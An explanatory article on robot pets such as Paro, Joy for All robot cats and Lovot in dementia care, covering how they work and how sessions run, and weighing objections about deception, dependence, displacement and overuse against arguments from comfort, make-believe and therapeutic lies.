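# Robot pets in dementia care: dependence, deception and overuse

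## What robot pets are and how dementia care uses them

A robot pet is an animal-shaped robot that responds to touch or sound and is designed for comfort and company rather than chores. Care homes, hospitals and families give robot pets to people with dementia to calm them, occupy them or start a conversation. Researchers have studied Paro, a Japanese robot seal, far more than any other model. Critics object that the robots deceive people who cannot tell that they are robots, that attachments to them can end in distress, and that care homes may use them in place of people. How serious these objections are depends partly on facts, including how dementia affects the people who have it.

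### Dementia and its symptoms

Dementia is a condition in which brain disease or injury damages memory, thinking and the ability to manage daily life, and it gets worse over time. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people had dementia in 2021 and attributes 60–70% of cases to Alzheimer's disease. Early on, a person forgets recent events, loses track of time, and has trouble following a conversation or making a decision. Familiar places can become confusing. Later, the person may no longer recognise family members or friends.

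Someone in the early stage of dementia may know that the furry robot seal is a machine, while someone in a late stage may forget this within a minute of being told. Many people are somewhere in between, and their symptoms vary from day to day. In *Health Fluctuations in Dementia*, Michalowsky, Engel and colleagues asked caregivers to keep a diary for 14 days, noting whether the person was better or worse than the day before. The caregivers reported fluctuations in 96% of the people, on an average of 7 of the 14 days, and memory and concentration were among the most common reasons. *Good days and bad days in dementia* reports that for an important share of patients, a bad day brings more of the same symptoms rather than different ones. The diary study did not test whether people could tell a robot from an animal, so it does not show that a resident's belief about the seal changes from day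 to day. Still, it seems unwise to assess that belief only once, at admission.

Dementia also brings behavioural and psychological symptoms, such as agitation, aggression, anxiety, depression and apathy. Researchers often measure them with a short questionnaire, the NPI-Q, which Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) used in Japanese group homes in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*. For each of 12 items, including delusions, irritability, disinhibition, and disturbed sleep and eating, a carer rates the severity from 1 to 3 and the burden on carers from 0 to 5. Both ratings are the carer's judgement, so knowing that a robot has just arrived could influence them.

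Sedating drugs are one way to manage these symptoms, but WHO advises staff to try non-drug approaches first, even when a person may hurt themselves or others. It says staff should consider medicines such as haloperidol and risperidone only when clearly needed, with caution and under close supervision. It also reports that care homes in many countries use physical and chemical restraints extensively, despite regulations. Robot pets appeal to homes as something to try before drugs. A recreational officer in an Australian home, interviewed for *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (Koh, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), complained that some colleagues' first thought was "let's medicate" when a robot cat would have been enough. This is one worker's opinion, but pooled trials do suggest that robot pets reduce medication use somewhat.

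Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, points out in his presentations that live animals can cause allergies, bite people and spread infections, and that house rules often forbid them. Animals can also refuse to cooperate, which may upset a patient further.

### How Paro works

Shibata, an engineer at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, began work on animal robots for therapy in 1993. Paro went on sale in Japan in 2005, in its eighth generation. It is shaped like a baby harp seal, is 57 cm long, and weighs 2.55 kg, about as much as a small newborn. Its artificial fur contains silver ions to protect against bacteria and viruses, because many people in a care home will touch it.

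Paro has twelve touch sensors, two light sensors, three microphones and a posture sensor beneath its fur, according to the parts list in *Therapeutic Seal Robot* (Shibata, 2016). *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a temperature sensor. Seven motors move the robot: two in the neck, one in each front flipper, one for the rear flippers and one for each eyelid. Paro cannot crawl, but it tilts its head, moves its flippers, blinks and makes seal-like cries.

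When a resident strokes the robot, its touch sensors distinguish petting from hitting or poking, and its program responds to petting with a favourable movement or sound. The robot also responds favourably to a hug, which its posture sensor detects, and unfavourably to being laid on its back. Its microphones detect the direction of sounds, and it can react to a greeting or a name.

The robot adapts by a simple rule, described in a brochure from its vendor, PARO Robots. It stores what it was doing just before someone touched it, and is designed to repeat that action after a stroke and avoid it after a blow. Over weeks, this shifts its behaviour towards whatever its user rewards, and it comes to respond to a new name if people keep using one. Inoue and colleagues, whose co-authors include Shibata, describe the result as increasingly affectionate gestures. The user perceives affection in movements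 that the robot produces in response to touch, sound, light and posture.

Paro's unfavourable response to rough handling makes sense for a pet but is less suited to dementia care. People with dementia do not always control their actions, and a cry from Paro might make an agitated person worse, as JETRO's *Meet Japanese Companies with Quality*, a profile from Japan's trade promotion body, acknowledges.

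Paro costs about 6,000 US dollars, or roughly 6,000 euros in Europe and 8,000 Australian dollars in Australia.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has treated Paro since 2009 as a biofeedback device in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. The regulation, which Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.5050* reproduces, defines such a device as an instrument that gives a visual or auditory signal corresponding to a physiological parameter, such as brain waves, muscle activity or skin temperature, so that the patient can learn to control that parameter. Paro, a robotic seal that squeaks, does not clearly fit this definition. The regulation also exempts battery-powered prescription devices for relaxation training and muscle re-education from premarket notification, the usual step before sale. Paro's entry in the US device database, AccessGUDID's *PARO Robot* (2020), shows no premarket submission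 number, while its stated uses range from agitation and wandering to the rehabilitation of swallowing. Class II status determines which rules apply to Paro, but it does not mean that the FDA reviewed the trials and found that Paro works.

The label still has practical effects. American doctors can prescribe sessions with Paro. In July 2025, Shibata gave the example of a patient in Texas with depression who was prescribed 20 minutes, three times a week, for three months. Medicare and private insurers accept claims for the therapy, according to *PARO Robots* (2019), a company profile on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA. Paro also has medical device status in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore, but in Japan it is only a "welfare device", as Shibata (2022) notes.

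### Cheaper pets, cleverer pets and robots that talk

Joy for All robot cats and dogs cost about 110 to 130 euros each, according to *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023), so most homes that want a robot pet do not need to spend 6,000 euros. The pets have touch and movement sensors. The cat meows and rolls over, and the dog barks. There is also a chirping bird, but no resident chose it when the Australian home offered all three. The robots look like animals people have owned, which may matter more than engineering. The home's recreational officer recalled an earlier robot seal that ended up in a cupboard "because it didn't relate to anybody". JustoCat, another robotic cat, and Tombot's robotic golden retriever are also modelled on familiar household animals.

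Unlike Paro, which stays where someone puts it, Lovot and Aibo can move around. Lovot moves on wheels, uses cameras and microphones to recognise faces and react to its name, and follows people around to seek their touch. This makes it a little harder than with Paro for a person who has lost interest to stop interacting. Aibo, Sony's robotic dog, first went on sale in 1999. It waddles, barks, cocks its head, and stores its owner's face and the layout of its surroundings. Sony no longer makes it, but ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) describes a programme in which the company repairs donated Aibos and places them in hospitals and other facilities.

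Newer conversational systems are not robot pets, but French institutions are trying them on the same patients and for some of the same purposes. Blick's *En France, l'IA se met au service des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026), an AFP report, describes two. At the Broca hospital in Paris, a humanoid robot called Miroki chats with patients and leads memory and attention exercises. In a home in the south-west, seven of the 29 residents with Alzheimer's are testing Livana, an AI voice on a telephone. Families supply happy memories in advance. One resident, aged 83, hears what she takes for her grandson Bastien, tells him she has paid her taxes, and hands the phone back when she tires of it after about ten minutes. The tool calms agitated residents and can occupy them while they wait if the home is short of staff. A voice that answers as one's own grandson leaves very little room for the make-believe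 possible with a toy cat, which a person can treat as an animal while knowing it is a machine.

It is uncertain how many robot pets are used in dementia care. According to the JAXA profile, there were more than 6,000 Paros in over 30 countries by 2019, with users ranging from children to the elderly. Koh and colleagues, writing about the ethics of pet robots in 2023, reported that distributors had placed over 20,000 Joy for All pets with older adults in the United States. Both figures count robots distributed, some of which are surely unused. In 2021, the same researchers interviewed 22 staff and managers from eight Irish nursing homes, who were not a representative sample. Thirteen had seen a pet robot before, and seven had used one with residents with dementia.

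### What happens in a session

In a facilitated session, a carer or researcher guides residents' contact with the robot. Ohno, Zeid and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, observed such sessions with ten residents in a Canadian dementia unit. The sessions took place twice a week for four weeks and lasted about 40 minutes each. The facilitators began by asking for assent, a person's expressed willingness to take part when they cannot give full legal consent, and asked again as Paro passed from one resident to the next. Each turn lasted 5 to 10 minutes, but the facilitators ended it if the resident showed any discomfort in words or behaviour. Staff set the robot within reach, guided residents' hands to the fur, put its sounds into words and invited a reply. They would tell a resident, "He likes you," or "She's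 talking to you."

Seven of the ten residents regularly handled Paro. The other three preferred to watch, and one of them said that seeing the others with it made him happy. Using the robot took a good deal of work. Staff had to steady it on the laps of some residents in wheelchairs who could not hold it. Someone had to wipe it down, sanitise hands and keep it charged. Staff also worried that residents would try to feed it, as they had done with another robotic animal.

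In a non-facilitated session, staff leave people with the robot. The Japanese trial by Inoue and colleagues used a strict protocol for this. After lunch, staff placed Paro on the central table of the day room, one robot for every four or five participants, and announced "PARO is here" and "Please play with PARO". They could help a resident get to the robot, and they stepped in if one person monopolised it, but they were not to encourage or guide the play. The researchers could not use cameras, so they checked this with audio recordings. After an hour, staff announced that it was time to put Paro away and took it out of the room. Some groups had one session a week and others had three, for a month. Family members or guardians had given consent, staff consulted the residents themselves on the day, and anyone who showed an aversion to the robot did not take part.

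Even here, someone decided when to bring the robot and when to take it away, and loosely watched the table. Ordinary care homes may not follow either model. In the Australian study, staff could choose between the two kinds of session but facilitated every one, for 5 to 20 minutes depending on the resident. In the Canadian unit, the manager wanted something that "frees up a little bit of time for the staff", which a facilitated session does not do. When Hung and colleagues returned to a home where they had left a Paro after their project, staff had placed it directly with residents, without supervision.

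### Four separate worries

Deception means causing or sustaining, intentionally or not, a false belief that the robot is alive, feels or cares. A carer who tells a resident "He likes you" helps to sustain such a belief if the resident thinks the robot seal is a living animal, but not if the resident is playing along.

Dependence is an attachment to a robot pet strong enough to disrupt daily life or cause distress when the robot is absent. The Irish interviews describe a resident whose attachment disrupted her daily routine.

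Displacement is the loss of human contact when a robot takes its place. In *Exploring Elder Care Robotics*, Krasniansky retells the sociologist Sherry Turkle's account of a son who found it much easier to leave his mother's nursing home when she had Paro for company. If he visits less often as a result, that counts as displacement even if she seems content.

Overuse means using the robot for longer, or for more purposes, than is good for the person, including in place of care they are owed. A home can overuse a robot without cutting any visits, for instance by giving a robot seal to a resident who is restless because she is in pain.

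## The case that robot pets wrong people even when they comfort them

Suppose that a resident with dementia strokes a robot seal after lunch, calms down, and shows no distress when staff take it away. Her daughter visits as often as before. The resident has not become dependent on the robot, it has not replaced human company, and staff have not overused it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) implies that the staff may still have wronged her, because her comfort depends on a mistake about what the robot is.

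Sparrow was writing about Aibo and about lonely older people in general, not about dementia. Promotional material of the time described Aibo as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts" rather than a toy. Four years later, *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), co-written with Linda Sparrow, an aged care consultant, extended the argument to every robot that might serve as a carer or companion in old age. Neither paper is mainly about the resident with the seal, and when the argument is applied to her, some parts get stronger and others nearly disappear.

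### The argument

Put together, the two papers argue roughly as follows.

1. A person gets the most important benefits of a robot pet only by believing, consciously or not, something false about it, such as that it is fond of them.
2. A good life requires real relationships, and the feeling of having them is no substitute.
3. Each of us has some duty to see the world as it is.
4. So the comfort is not the benefit it seems to be, and people who supply the robot in order to produce it, or who foresee that it will work this way, do wrong.

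Sparrow reaches the first claim by asking what people get from real pets. Stroking an animal relaxes people and can lower their blood pressure, and Sparrow grants that a soft, warm robot might one day do the same. A pet also gives its owner something to talk about with other people, as Sparrow grants a robot could. But the larger benefits depend on the animal having its own experiences. A dog can share a walk because it experiences the walk. Its owner can be kind to it because it can suffer, and she feels wanted because it really relies on her. A robot has no experiences, so anyone who feels loved by one must think, at some level, that it loves them back.

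Sparrow also thinks that the nuisance of keeping a pet is part of its value, because people become involved with a creature by meeting its demands. Yet much of the robots' appeal is that they spare people the difficulties of a real pet. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), a popular attack on the "cheap compassion" of robot dogs, quotes a commenter who found losing a dog too heartbreaking to ever get another and thinks a robot would be perfect. Sparrow would presumably reply that a robot nobody can lose in this way is not much of a companion.

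The argument is weakest in its claim that owners are mistaken "at some level". Sparrow expects most owners to know that their pet is a robot. If they still say that they love it as they would a real animal, Sparrow infers that they subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. But then any affection for a robot counts as evidence of a hidden delusion, and it is hard to see what could count against the claim. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, describe a man with dementia who plainly enjoyed Paro, talked about the pets he had owned, and told the robot, "whoever made you was very clever". It seems more natural to take him at his word than to assume that he also held a contrary belief subconsciously.

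Sparrow and Sparrow accept that a robot might amuse people who are not deluded, but they compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant, unlikely to make a lasting difference, and no replacement for human contact. They are predicting how much an undeceived person can gain, and trials could show that they are wrong.

### The experience machine

The Sparrows support the claim about real relationships with a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted and make them believe the experiences were real. Many people say they would not plug in permanently. If pleasant experiences were all that mattered, refusing would make no sense, so these people must also care about actually having friends and doing things. The Sparrows argue that most of us want others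 to love us, and that someone who falsely believes others love her has not got what she wants.

In Sparrow's earlier version, we connect our grandparents in a nursing home to a virtual reality machine. They seem to spend their days at parties, at ballroom dances and on ski slopes, but they are lying in a drab room and hardly see anyone. Sparrow thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents knew about the illusion and preferred it. Sparrow adds that if happiness need not rest on an accurate view of the world, it would be simpler to give lonely old people opiates than to build them expensive robot dogs.

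The thought experiment is a good objection to the view that only feelings matter. But Sparrow's stronger conclusion, that illusory experiences "do not count for anything in a human life", does not follow from it. A person can refuse to swap her whole life for an illusion and still think a pleasant illusion is better than an hour of fear. The 2006 paper is more careful. It accepts that happiness is better than sadness, other things being equal, but argues that other things are rarely equal.

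The machine also takes over a whole life, whereas a resident's turn with Paro in the Canadian dementia unit lasted minutes, and she had company throughout. The opiate comparison has a similar problem. Opiates dull a person's contact with everything around her, while, as Sparrow concedes, a robot on the table can give residents something to talk about.

A closer match for the machine would be a home run by robots, with no human staff or visitors. *Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) imagines one in a long, windowless building between two factories. Robots serve the meals, beds turn their occupants, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them. Robot companions chat to them constantly. The residents seem happy, especially those with dementia, and no outsider has entered the building for five years.

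Sparrow calls this a dystopia and now explains why with an "objective list" theory of welfare, on which certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Sparrow no longer appeals to people's desires. People in miserable circumstances learn to want less, so getting what they want is a poor guide to whether their lives are going well. The list includes recognition, meaning social relations that acknowledge someone as a particular person and a valued member of a community. It also includes respect, meaning relations in which her aims count as much as anyone else's. Sparrow holds that only people can provide these, and that they make life better for someone with severe dementia even if she is unaware of them.

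This change matters a great deal for dementia because the later argument does not depend on the person having a view about whether affection is genuine. The earlier argument relied on what "most of us" want, and a person in a late stage may have no view on the question.

However, the example of the windowless building shows that residents need people around them, not that a robot seal takes anything from them. They lack recognition and respect because nobody is there. If the staff came back, a resident could have a seal on her lap without losing either. The 2015 argument is therefore strongest as an argument against replacing carers. For the woman whose daughter still visits, the objection has to rest on the deception itself.

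### Whether the duty to see truly binds someone who cannot

Sparrow describes the duty to see the world accurately as weak. Some self-deception is useful, since overestimating their abilities can help people perform better. The duty applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship, and even then Sparrow thinks the user is foolish or misguided rather than unethical. Sparrow's serious charge is against people who design, make or supply the robot intending or foreseeing that users will form attachments based on false beliefs.

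A resident who forgets within a minute that the seal is a machine has not neglected a duty to attend to reality, because nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Calling her sentimental would be unkind and inaccurate. In a later paper, *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) holds that kindness towards a robot is morally neutral at best, but makes an exception where the person forgivably mistakes it for a real animal.

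That excuses the resident but not necessarily her carers. Sparrow and Sparrow say that it is sad to be deceived about the world and bad to prolong such a deception. One could also argue that her incapacity makes the deception worse, because someone who cannot check what she hears depends more than most people on the honesty of those around her.

It is hard to say what honesty about a robot seal would protect. Lies usually do damage because people act on them or because they deprive someone of a decision. A resident who believes the seal is alive might offer it food or worry that it is cold, but she bases few decisions on that belief. *We need to talk about deception* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) makes a more practical argument, that the illusion of sentience encourages misplaced trust in robots and leads people to use them for unsuitable work with vulnerable people. This seems a bigger danger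 with a talking robot that gives advice than with a seal, since people could entrust little to a seal.

The objection is stronger for people between the early and late stages of dementia. Someone who takes the robot seal for an animal on Tuesday may see on Wednesday that it is a machine and ask why everybody played along. She can resent the deception and trust the staff less afterwards. Carers might defend what they said as a therapeutic lie, an untruth told to spare her distress, but they would owe her that defence, while they might not owe it to someone who will never ask.

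### Soft toys, stories and real animals

An argument against robot pets would be too broad if it also ruled out teddy bears and novels. Sparrow sees nothing wrong with giving an elderly relative a robot for entertainment, which he compares to giving them a television or a spinning top. But if the relative begins to treat the robot as a real pet, he argues, the giver has done them a disservice. If the giver hoped for, intended or foresaw this, the giver has wronged them.

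On Sparrow's view, it is wrong to give a woman even a plush seal without motors so that she will think it is alive, though there is nothing wrong with giving her one because she likes to hold it. This is consistent, but it has an implication that is hard to accept. Some carers give dolls to people with dementia, and this can comfort them. Sparrow's view implies that a carer who gives a resident a doll, foreseeing that she will take it for a baby, wrongs her. At least one critic has accepted that conclusion, since Sharkey and Wood report that Cayton condemned doll therapy as deceit. Others will be more confident that the doll is harmless than that Sparrow's premises are true, and they can reasonably conclude that at least one of the premises is false.

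In a 2010 reply to the Sparrows, which Lancaster University summarises, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh similarly compares relationships with robots to those that children have with dolls and teddy bears, or that adults have with their pets and favourite gadgets. Sparrow would object to including pets. An owner who thinks her indifferent cat adores her overestimates its affection, but the cat still gets hungry and can suffer, and she can be kind to it. A person who thinks a robot cat adores her is attributing feelings to something that has none.

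That seems a fair answer, at least for cats and dogs, and it doesn't depend on Sparrow's more contentious belief that animals can be brave or honest. It would be less convincing for a pet such as a stick insect.

Our responses to fiction pose another problem for Sparrow's argument. People cry over characters they know to be imaginary, and nobody calls them deluded. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, uses this to argue that affection for a robot pet need not be sentimental. Sweeney's *Social Robots* develops the idea into a theory in which the user creates a "fictional overlay" with its own wants and needs and becomes attached to the overlay. Sweeney thinks such attachments enhance life but give us no moral obligations to the robot.

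The comparison with fiction isn't perfect. In *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots*, Blatter and Weber-Guskar observe that some people's feelings about robots motivate them as ordinary emotions do and fictional ones typically don't. Some care home residents try to feed the robot, for example, while someone who pities a starving character in a film doesn't try to feed the character. Blatter and Weber-Guskar think that a theory of robots as depictions can accommodate this difference, though the difference still needs explaining.

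A more serious limit is that fiction requires an audience that knows it is fiction. The man who complimented Paro's maker could be enjoying make-believe, and his case refutes the claim that comfort from a robot pet always depends on a false belief. But it doesn't answer the objection for a resident who thinks the seal is a live animal. Research on what residents actually believe is needed to find out how many are in each position.

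Coeckelbergh returned to the subject in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021), asking how much illusion it takes to hinder virtue and how much reality matters morally. These are good questions for Sparrow, because belief about a robot is seldom all or nothing. Someone can know that it is a machine, forget this for a minute while stroking it, and remember again when the robot needs charging.

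### Turkle and relationships in which only one side feels

Sherry Turkle is concerned more with the kind of relationship people have with robot pets than with what they believe about them. She writes about "relational" artifacts, which include robotic pets. Catholic World Report's *The “dark heart” of human-robot companionship* explains that such artifacts seem to their users to want care. Turkle uses "robotic moment" for a time when people have become ready to accept these machines as company, including for the old.

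Paro's designers meant its face and cries to encourage nurturing, but a resident who comforts it gives real tenderness to something that cannot receive it. Nor can it feel anything for her when she is upset. Sparrow and Sparrow say that sometimes the only fitting response to another person's suffering is to acknowledge that we share the same frailties, as when a friend's grief moves us to tears. A robot cannot respond this way because it does not have those frailties.

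This objection applies even to people who know exactly what the robot is, which makes it stronger than Sparrow's in their case. Replying that someone is only pretending doesn't answer it, because she may still be giving her affection to a thing that feels nothing. In *Heartstrings and Hardware*, Abbasian and Ashar raise the same worry about Lovot, whose warmth, gaze and cooing invite attachment. They ask whether it subtly teaches older adults to bond with machines that cannot reciprocate, though they support its use alongside human care.

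Still, a one-sided attachment isn't obviously harmful. People talk to photographs of dead husbands and look after gardens, though neither is aware of them. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott objects to dismissing robot companions as "faux" and suggests that a robot could be both a tool and a companion. Even without accepting that suggestion, one can think that a resident can enjoy looking after something that doesn't return the attention.

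Turkle's worry is more persuasive when it concerns the family. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Advanced Care & Aging* (2019) quotes her passage about Tim, who found it easier to leave his mother once she had Paro. Turkle asks whether the good feeling the robot provides deceives people into feeling less need to visit. Here Tim is the one at risk of being deceived, and doubts about what a person with dementia can know or want don't apply to him. He has all his faculties and knows that Paro is a robot, but he may still come to believe that his mother has company.

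### Objectification, infantilisation and dignity

Sparrow and Sparrow also argue that deceiving people for their own happiness treats them "as objects to be manipulated to serve our ends", even when their happiness is one of those ends. This objection would apply even if the deception did the resident nothing but good. It follows Immanuel Kant's principle that we must respect people as ends in themselves. A carer who says "He likes you" to a resident who takes the words literally is managing her instead of dealing with her as a person, whether the carer wants to cheer her up or to get ten quiet minutes for paperwork.

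The argument depends on somebody intending to deceive, so it counts against some ways of using the robot much more than others. The announcement in the Japanese trial, "PARO is here", was true. According to Sharkey and Wood, Paro's European distributors require buyers to take training, in which they are told to present Paro as a "seal robot" and to avoid calling it a real animal. A carer who follows this advice does not lie. She may still foresee that a resident will misunderstand, and Sparrow would hold her responsible for that, but foreseeing a misunderstanding is quite different from manipulating someone.

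Another objection is that robot pets infantilise people, treating adults as children. Sharkey and Wood imagine a person with dementia blowing kisses to Paro, the robot seal, and ask whether this demeans them in other people's eyes. Some carers, visiting relatives and fellow residents have found doll therapy patronising in the same way. Sharkey and Wood suspect that Paro will fare better, because people find robots interesting, most adults seem to respond to Paro with real pleasure, and today's adults never had robot seals as childhood toys. They offer these reasons as guesses and call for evidence. The third reason wouldn't apply to a robot puppy that looks like an ordinary toy.

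Deception and infantilisation tend to affect different people. A resident who knows the robot is a toy, and can see that staff expect him to coo over it, may feel treated like a child, whereas one who thinks it is a real animal is unlikely to. A home could therefore humiliate residents even if none of them mistook the robot for an animal.

It is less clear what "dignity" adds to this. Sharkey and Wood point out that people use the word both for a worth that nobody can take away and for something that bad treatment can destroy. To define it more precisely, they use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which lists ten things a person must be able to do or be to live with dignity. One of them, affiliation, includes the social basis for self-respect and freedom from humiliation. A neglected resident with nothing else to do might play with the seal and feel humiliated by it,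 and badly trained staff might make fun of her. But the robot might also give her more play, emotional attachment and company, which are on the same list. *Ethical Considerations Regarding the Use of Social Robots in the Fourth Age* also starts from capabilities, adapts them to the oldest old, and uses Paro to argue that ethical judgements should depend on context. Dignity is therefore a reason for homes to watch how each resident fares with the robot, but not a general reason to refuse it.

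Members of the public seem only mildly troubled by these objections. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, surveyed 67 visitors to an exhibition after letting them handle Paro and three other robot animals. In response to an open question about ethical concerns, 40 had none, four mentioned deception and one mentioned infantilisation. The visitors also rated a list of possible concerns from 1 to 7. Deception and infantilisation both averaged about 3.4, well below unequal access to the robots, at 4.7. The visitors' average age was 28, and they were judging what would be acceptable for other people.

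Sparrow and Sparrow propose a much more demanding test, a deliberative poll in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and critics, consider realistic alternatives such as better-funded human care, and then vote. They think such a group would be highly unlikely to endorse most of the proposed uses of robots.

This is an odd test for an objection in principle, because the older people might say yes. In a later paper, from 2015, Sparrow accepts that the appeal to free choice has some force, but answers that people choose from the options society has left them, that they adapt to poor ones, and that their own view of their interests does not settle the matter. The first two points are good reasons to distrust a choice between a robot and nothing. They are much weaker against someone who decides at 70, knowing what Paro is and with good human care on offer, that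 she would like one if she ever develops dementia. Carers who later put the seal in her lap are doing what she asked, and it is hard to see how that treats her as an object.

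## The case for using robot pets where they bring comfort

Few people leave instructions about whether they would want a robot pet if they developed dementia, so carers usually have to decide without them, often while the resident is frightened or crying. Defenders of robot pets think it is often acceptable to give a resident one, even if the resident will believe it is a real animal. They appeal to the comfort itself, to make-believe, to practices that dementia care already accepts, and to conditions under which deceiving a patient is permissible. These arguments are independent, so someone who rejects one can still accept another.

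### Comfort, a harmless mistake and the alternative of drugs

The simplest argument is based on outcomes. A resident who has been pacing and shouting settles down with a robot cat on her lap, believing it is alive. Her mistake does her no identifiable harm, while another hour of fear would clearly have been bad for her. *Grief, Trauma and Mistaken Identity* sets out the underlying principle that deception can be permissible if telling the truth would cause avoidable harm, or if withholding it creates benefits that the person could not get otherwise.

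The case for robot pets is strongest when the alternative is a sedating drug. *Staff-mediated doll therapy in Chinese residential dementia care* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists sedation, strokes, pneumonia and death among the risks of antipsychotics for frail people with dementia, and describes the drugs' average benefit for behavioural symptoms as modest. *Therapeutic Doll Interventions for People Living with Dementia in Care Homes* reports that homes still use them widely. Even someone who shares Sparrow's concern for seeing the world accurately should prefer a robot cat here, because sedation would cut a woman off from much more of the world than a false belief about the cat would.

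This comparison only works if the robot replaces the drug. Usually the alternative is a walk, some music or a chat, none of which requires a false belief. Calmer residents also don't automatically get fewer drugs. In the trial by Cui and colleagues, residents given dolls had fewer symptoms but no clear reduction in medication, since doctors decide on prescriptions and homes review them on their own schedules. Relief from fear matters even if it doesn't reduce medication, but the case then depends on how much relief robot pets bring compared with honest alternatives, which trials would need to measure.

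### Make-believe

Another defence is that much of the interaction with robot pets is make-believe, so there is no deception for the comfort to outweigh. Koh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people with dementia wanted to bond with a robot pet or look after it even though they knew it was not a real animal. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Coeckelbergh compares such illusions to a magic show. The magician and the audience create the illusion together, and the audience can enjoy it while knowing it is a trick.

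*Robot Dilemmas*, a study by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues, draws on 93 interviews with people working at 13 nursing homes and on visits to eight homes. A Swedish assistant nurse made a similar comparison to the researchers, saying that repeatedly taking off a robot's fur to show a resident the battery slot was like sitting next to someone in the cinema and insisting on explaining the special effects.

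As with fiction, this defence only covers people who know what they are watching, and Sharkey and Sharkey think that older people with cognitive limitations are less likely to know. It can also be hard for an observer to tell whether a resident is playing along or believes the robot is alive. Staff in the Swedish homes would ask a resident whether she had fed her cat, and she might answer that it had eaten loads. Two people sharing a joke could say the same, but the nurse who described these conversations thought residents did regard the robots as living. Another resident kept water and cat food in her room for her robot cat, which staff had permanently switched off, and praised it for being so calm and never making a fuss.

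When a patient sincerely asks whether a robot pet has feelings or wishes, a false answer is no longer part of a game. Tampere University's *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception*, a blog post by the researcher Tuuli Turja, describes an example from one of Shibata's talks. A therapist brings Paro to a restless patient and says, "Look who wanted to see you!" The patient relaxes while petting it, then asks whether it really wanted to see them, and the therapist says yes. Turja thinks there should be a way to say that it is a robot. The therapist's opening line could have been an invitation to play, but the patient then wanted to know whether it was true. Answering yes was a lie, and any justification for it would have to be something other than shared pretending.

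### Therapeutic lies

Carers often lie to people with dementia. Redmalm and colleagues cite a British study in which 93.3% of care home staff saw advantages in lying to residents and 1.8% said they never lied to them. In another study, 69% of psychiatrists had lied to patients with dementia. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* notes that many professionals admit to lying even where it breaches their codes of practice. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) gives the example of a carer who tells someone asking for a dead parent, "they'll come tomorrow". If that is acceptable, it seems odd to object to a carer who lets the same person believe that a toy cat is alive. One Swedish assistant nurse thought that pretending about a robot was fairly harmless compared with other common lies, such as announcing a visitor to get someone into the shower.

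Of course, a common practice can still be wrong. But people who have considered the question at length also accept some untruths. The Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, set up a panel of 21 people, two of whom had dementia, which met ten times between 2014 and 2016. Kirtley and Williamson's *What is Truth?* (2016) reports its conclusions. The panel arranged carers' responses on a scale running from truth to lies. Here is how the scale might apply to a resident who says that her robot cat is hungry:

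| Response | What a carer might do |
|---|---|
| Whole-truth telling | Explain that it is a robot and doesn't eat |
| Looking for alternative meaning | Find out whether she is hungry herself, or misses looking after someone |
| Distracting | Suggest a walk in the garden |
| Going along with | Tell her that she takes good care of it |
| Lying | Say that the cat had its dinner an hour ago |

The panel advises carers to start as close to the whole truth as possible and move down the scale only if the truth would cause unnecessary distress. It says carers should treat untruths like psychotropic drugs, using them cautiously and after trying other things. It defines a "lie" as a blatant untruth that the carer initiates, and allows lies only in extreme circumstances, to avoid physical or psychological harm. If the truth once upset someone, carers should not be afraid to try it again later, since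 the person's memory or perception may have changed.

*A Tangled Web* (2021) similarly concludes that well-meant deception can be justified but that there are often more respectful and less risky ways to help. The Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* (2019) suggests that when a person keeps asking about someone who has died, and their grief is severe, a carer can acknowledge the feelings and then gently move on to something the person enjoys. The carer could then offer a robot seal as a distraction, and call it a robot seal, without saying anything untrue.

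People with memory problems also seem to draw a similar distinction. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected lying with the intention to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in certain circumstances. The argument from existing practice is therefore much stronger for not correcting a resident who believes the robot is alive than for telling her that it is.

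### Doll therapy

Doll therapy is the closest precedent for robot pets. According to research that Sharkey and Sharkey cite, some residents come to believe that their doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and even give up their own bed so that it can sleep. Koh and colleagues point out that writers on doll therapy tend to see attachment to the doll as a way of meeting a need for safety or relieving stress. These writers also tend to argue that carers should respect a person's choice to have a doll. It would be strange to allow dolls but forbid robot cats just because they make sounds.

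But doll therapy doesn't require anyone to lie. Cui and colleagues randomised six Chinese nursing homes with 142 participating residents, and three of the homes offered each participant a doll. Staff had eight hours of training and held up to eight sessions of 20–30 minutes with each resident, who could then keep using the doll until week 12. Staff presented the doll as an optional object for comfort and activity, and avoided wording that required anyone to accept it as a real baby. Some relatives found this more acceptable than pretending it was one.

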